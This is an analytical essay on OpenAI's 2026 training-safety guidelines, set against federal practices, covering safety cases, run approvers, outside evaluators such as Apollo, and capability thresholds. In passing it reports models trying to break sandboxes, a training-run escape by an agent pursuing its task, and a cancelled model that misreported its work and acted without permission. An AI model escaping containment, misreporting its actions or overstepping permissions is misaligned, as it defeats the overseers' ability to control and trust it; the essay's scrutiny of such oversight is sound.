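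The guidelines are mostly practices, and OpenAI uses the term "best practices". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes checks on training data, penalties for models that exploit their test environments, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks the run. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

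Compared item by item, the two responses look alike:

| | Federal practices | OpenAI's September guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Training and evaluation, and possibly deployment | Reinforcement learning only |
| Containment | Minimal access and restricted networks | Sandboxes that models have tried to break |
| Records | Tamper-resistant logs | Transcripts that nobody can overwrite |
| Before a run | Structured risk assessment | Structured documentation, ideally a safety case |
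| Who decides | Senior leadership | Research lead, Head of Safety and Chief Scientist |
| Remaining risk | Recorded when the company restarts after an incident | Reviewed for completeness |

Without the headings, it would be hard to tell which column came from people who wanted a safety case. The main difference is what the documents written before a run are meant to become. A company completes a risk assessment by assessing the risks, but a safety case must also show that the run is safe enough. OpenAI has set itself the harder goal of making a safety case, but a list of safeguards does not meet it, because the list includes no reason to believe that the safeguards are sufficient together.

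Zvi similarly thinks the list would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries that enumerating risks leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. He would count a model's attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. The federal definition of a near miss, an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident, would cover at least some of these attempts, so the "checklist" is stricter on this point.

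OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out of the containment. At each stage OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access.

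That last evaluation is close to the top claim of a safety case, and it corrects the earlier assumption that the danger starts at release. OpenAI also wrote that the July incident had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Outsiders know what the protections are and that OpenAI judges them sufficient, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety case that argues this for a specific training run.

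### Who can stop a training run

Under the September guidelines, senior leaders approve a run. Zvi identifies them as the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. If all three must agree, each has a veto. Naming these roles is more specific than the federal phrase "senior leadership", and it lets people ask one named person afterwards why a run went ahead. The guidelines also provide for audits, escalation as incidents become more severe, and written dissents in which staff imagine before a run how it might fail.

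All three approvers work for OpenAI, and the safety veto may not be very independent of research. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in July the company put its safety teams under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. The interim head of safety systems reports to her. If that post is the "Head of Safety" in the guidelines, one of the three vetoes belongs to someone whose manager is also responsible for research. OpenAI's chief research officer argued that the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, which could also be true. A defence contractor's safety engineers also work for the company that builds the aircraft, but the customer can refuse the result.

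OpenAI has at least shown that it can withhold one of its own models. At about the time the guidelines came out, news broke that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, the chief executive, treated the decision as ordinary business, since users would not have liked the model. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because it doesn't show whether OpenAI would withhold a model that customers wanted but that failed a safety review.

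David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October bears on whether staff will use the rules on dissent. Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, wrote that the company was not careful enough. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports his argument that OpenAI relies on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. OpenAI replied that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to. Both statements fit the record, because OpenAI did pause for 11 days, but it did so after the escape.

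OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to raising concerns. The researchers warned in an open letter that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, some employees will now hesitate to file a written dissent, which requires them to put on record an objection to a run their employer wants.

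The November account is vague about review above the three approvers. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. Under the older framework, the advisory group made recommendations that leadership could reject. Neither arrangement lets the group stop a run by itself.

Outside challenge has begun on a small scale. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models, to assess its alignment work and safeguards. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and will examine four claims:

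- Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is more like a safety case than anything in the September list, because each claim could turn out to be false. But the exact wording matters. The July attack happened in an evaluation and the September escape in training, so neither would count against the claim about internal use. Whether they count against the other claims depends on whether an agent that breaks out to finish its task is "subverting" anyone.

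OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These terms seem better than the veto Anthropic held over METR's review in February. Zvi objects that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements also give the assessors no power to stop a run.

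### Proof at capability thresholds

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, extended the idea to the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the plan to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on how monitoring must improve at each threshold.

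This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. At the first threshold, the developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. That focus makes sense after September, when monitoring worked but containment failed.

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better. Perplexity is easy to measure and does not depend on anyone's choice of hacking challenges. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, notes that Pachocki himself acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step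 reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

Another possible problem is that perplexity may not distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was too deceptive to release, but hopes to train better models from the same base model. If it measures perplexity on the base, Astra and a safe successor would get the same score. Perplexity also doesn't reflect what a model can access, which affects how dangerous it is. Anthropic's models would have had the same perplexity on a machine that really was offline. OpenAI does propose to use other evaluations as well, and both points are inferences, but they suggest that developers would need a new argument for each model and setting, not just for each threshold.

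On the same day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on Congress to make such duties binding. According to La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA*, his proposals include mandatory risk assessments, tests by government agencies or authorised independent bodies, and outside evaluators with access like that of employees. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using an especially advanced new model to improve the next generation. The waiting period is a simple rule that a regulator could enforce without judging a safety argument, though it would also give reviewers time to read one.

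OpenAI's proposal does not specify a judge or a penalty. If the developer's own leadership decides whether a demonstration is convincing, the proposal adds little to the September guidelines. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form by early 2027 could be the judge, though its members would include the companies it judged.

### What developers can still decline to do

The ten federal practices are voluntary, and NIST has set no deadlines for the further guidance it plans. The National Law Review article predicts that courts and insurers will use the practices as a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. If that happens, a company that ignored them could be held liable after an accident, which is a weaker incentive than having to satisfy a reviewer before a run.

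OpenAI's guidelines apply only to OpenAI, which can change them. In September it was still working on a framework to codify them. If OpenAI wrote the approval rules into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state could presumably penalise it for breaking them. That would give OpenAI a reason to keep the wording loose, as it already is in "may be reviewed".

The agencies recommend sharing control incidents and near misses with the government and, where appropriate, the public. For training runs that go well, neither the agencies nor OpenAI has committed developers to publishing the risk assessment, the dissents or the three executives' reasons for approval.
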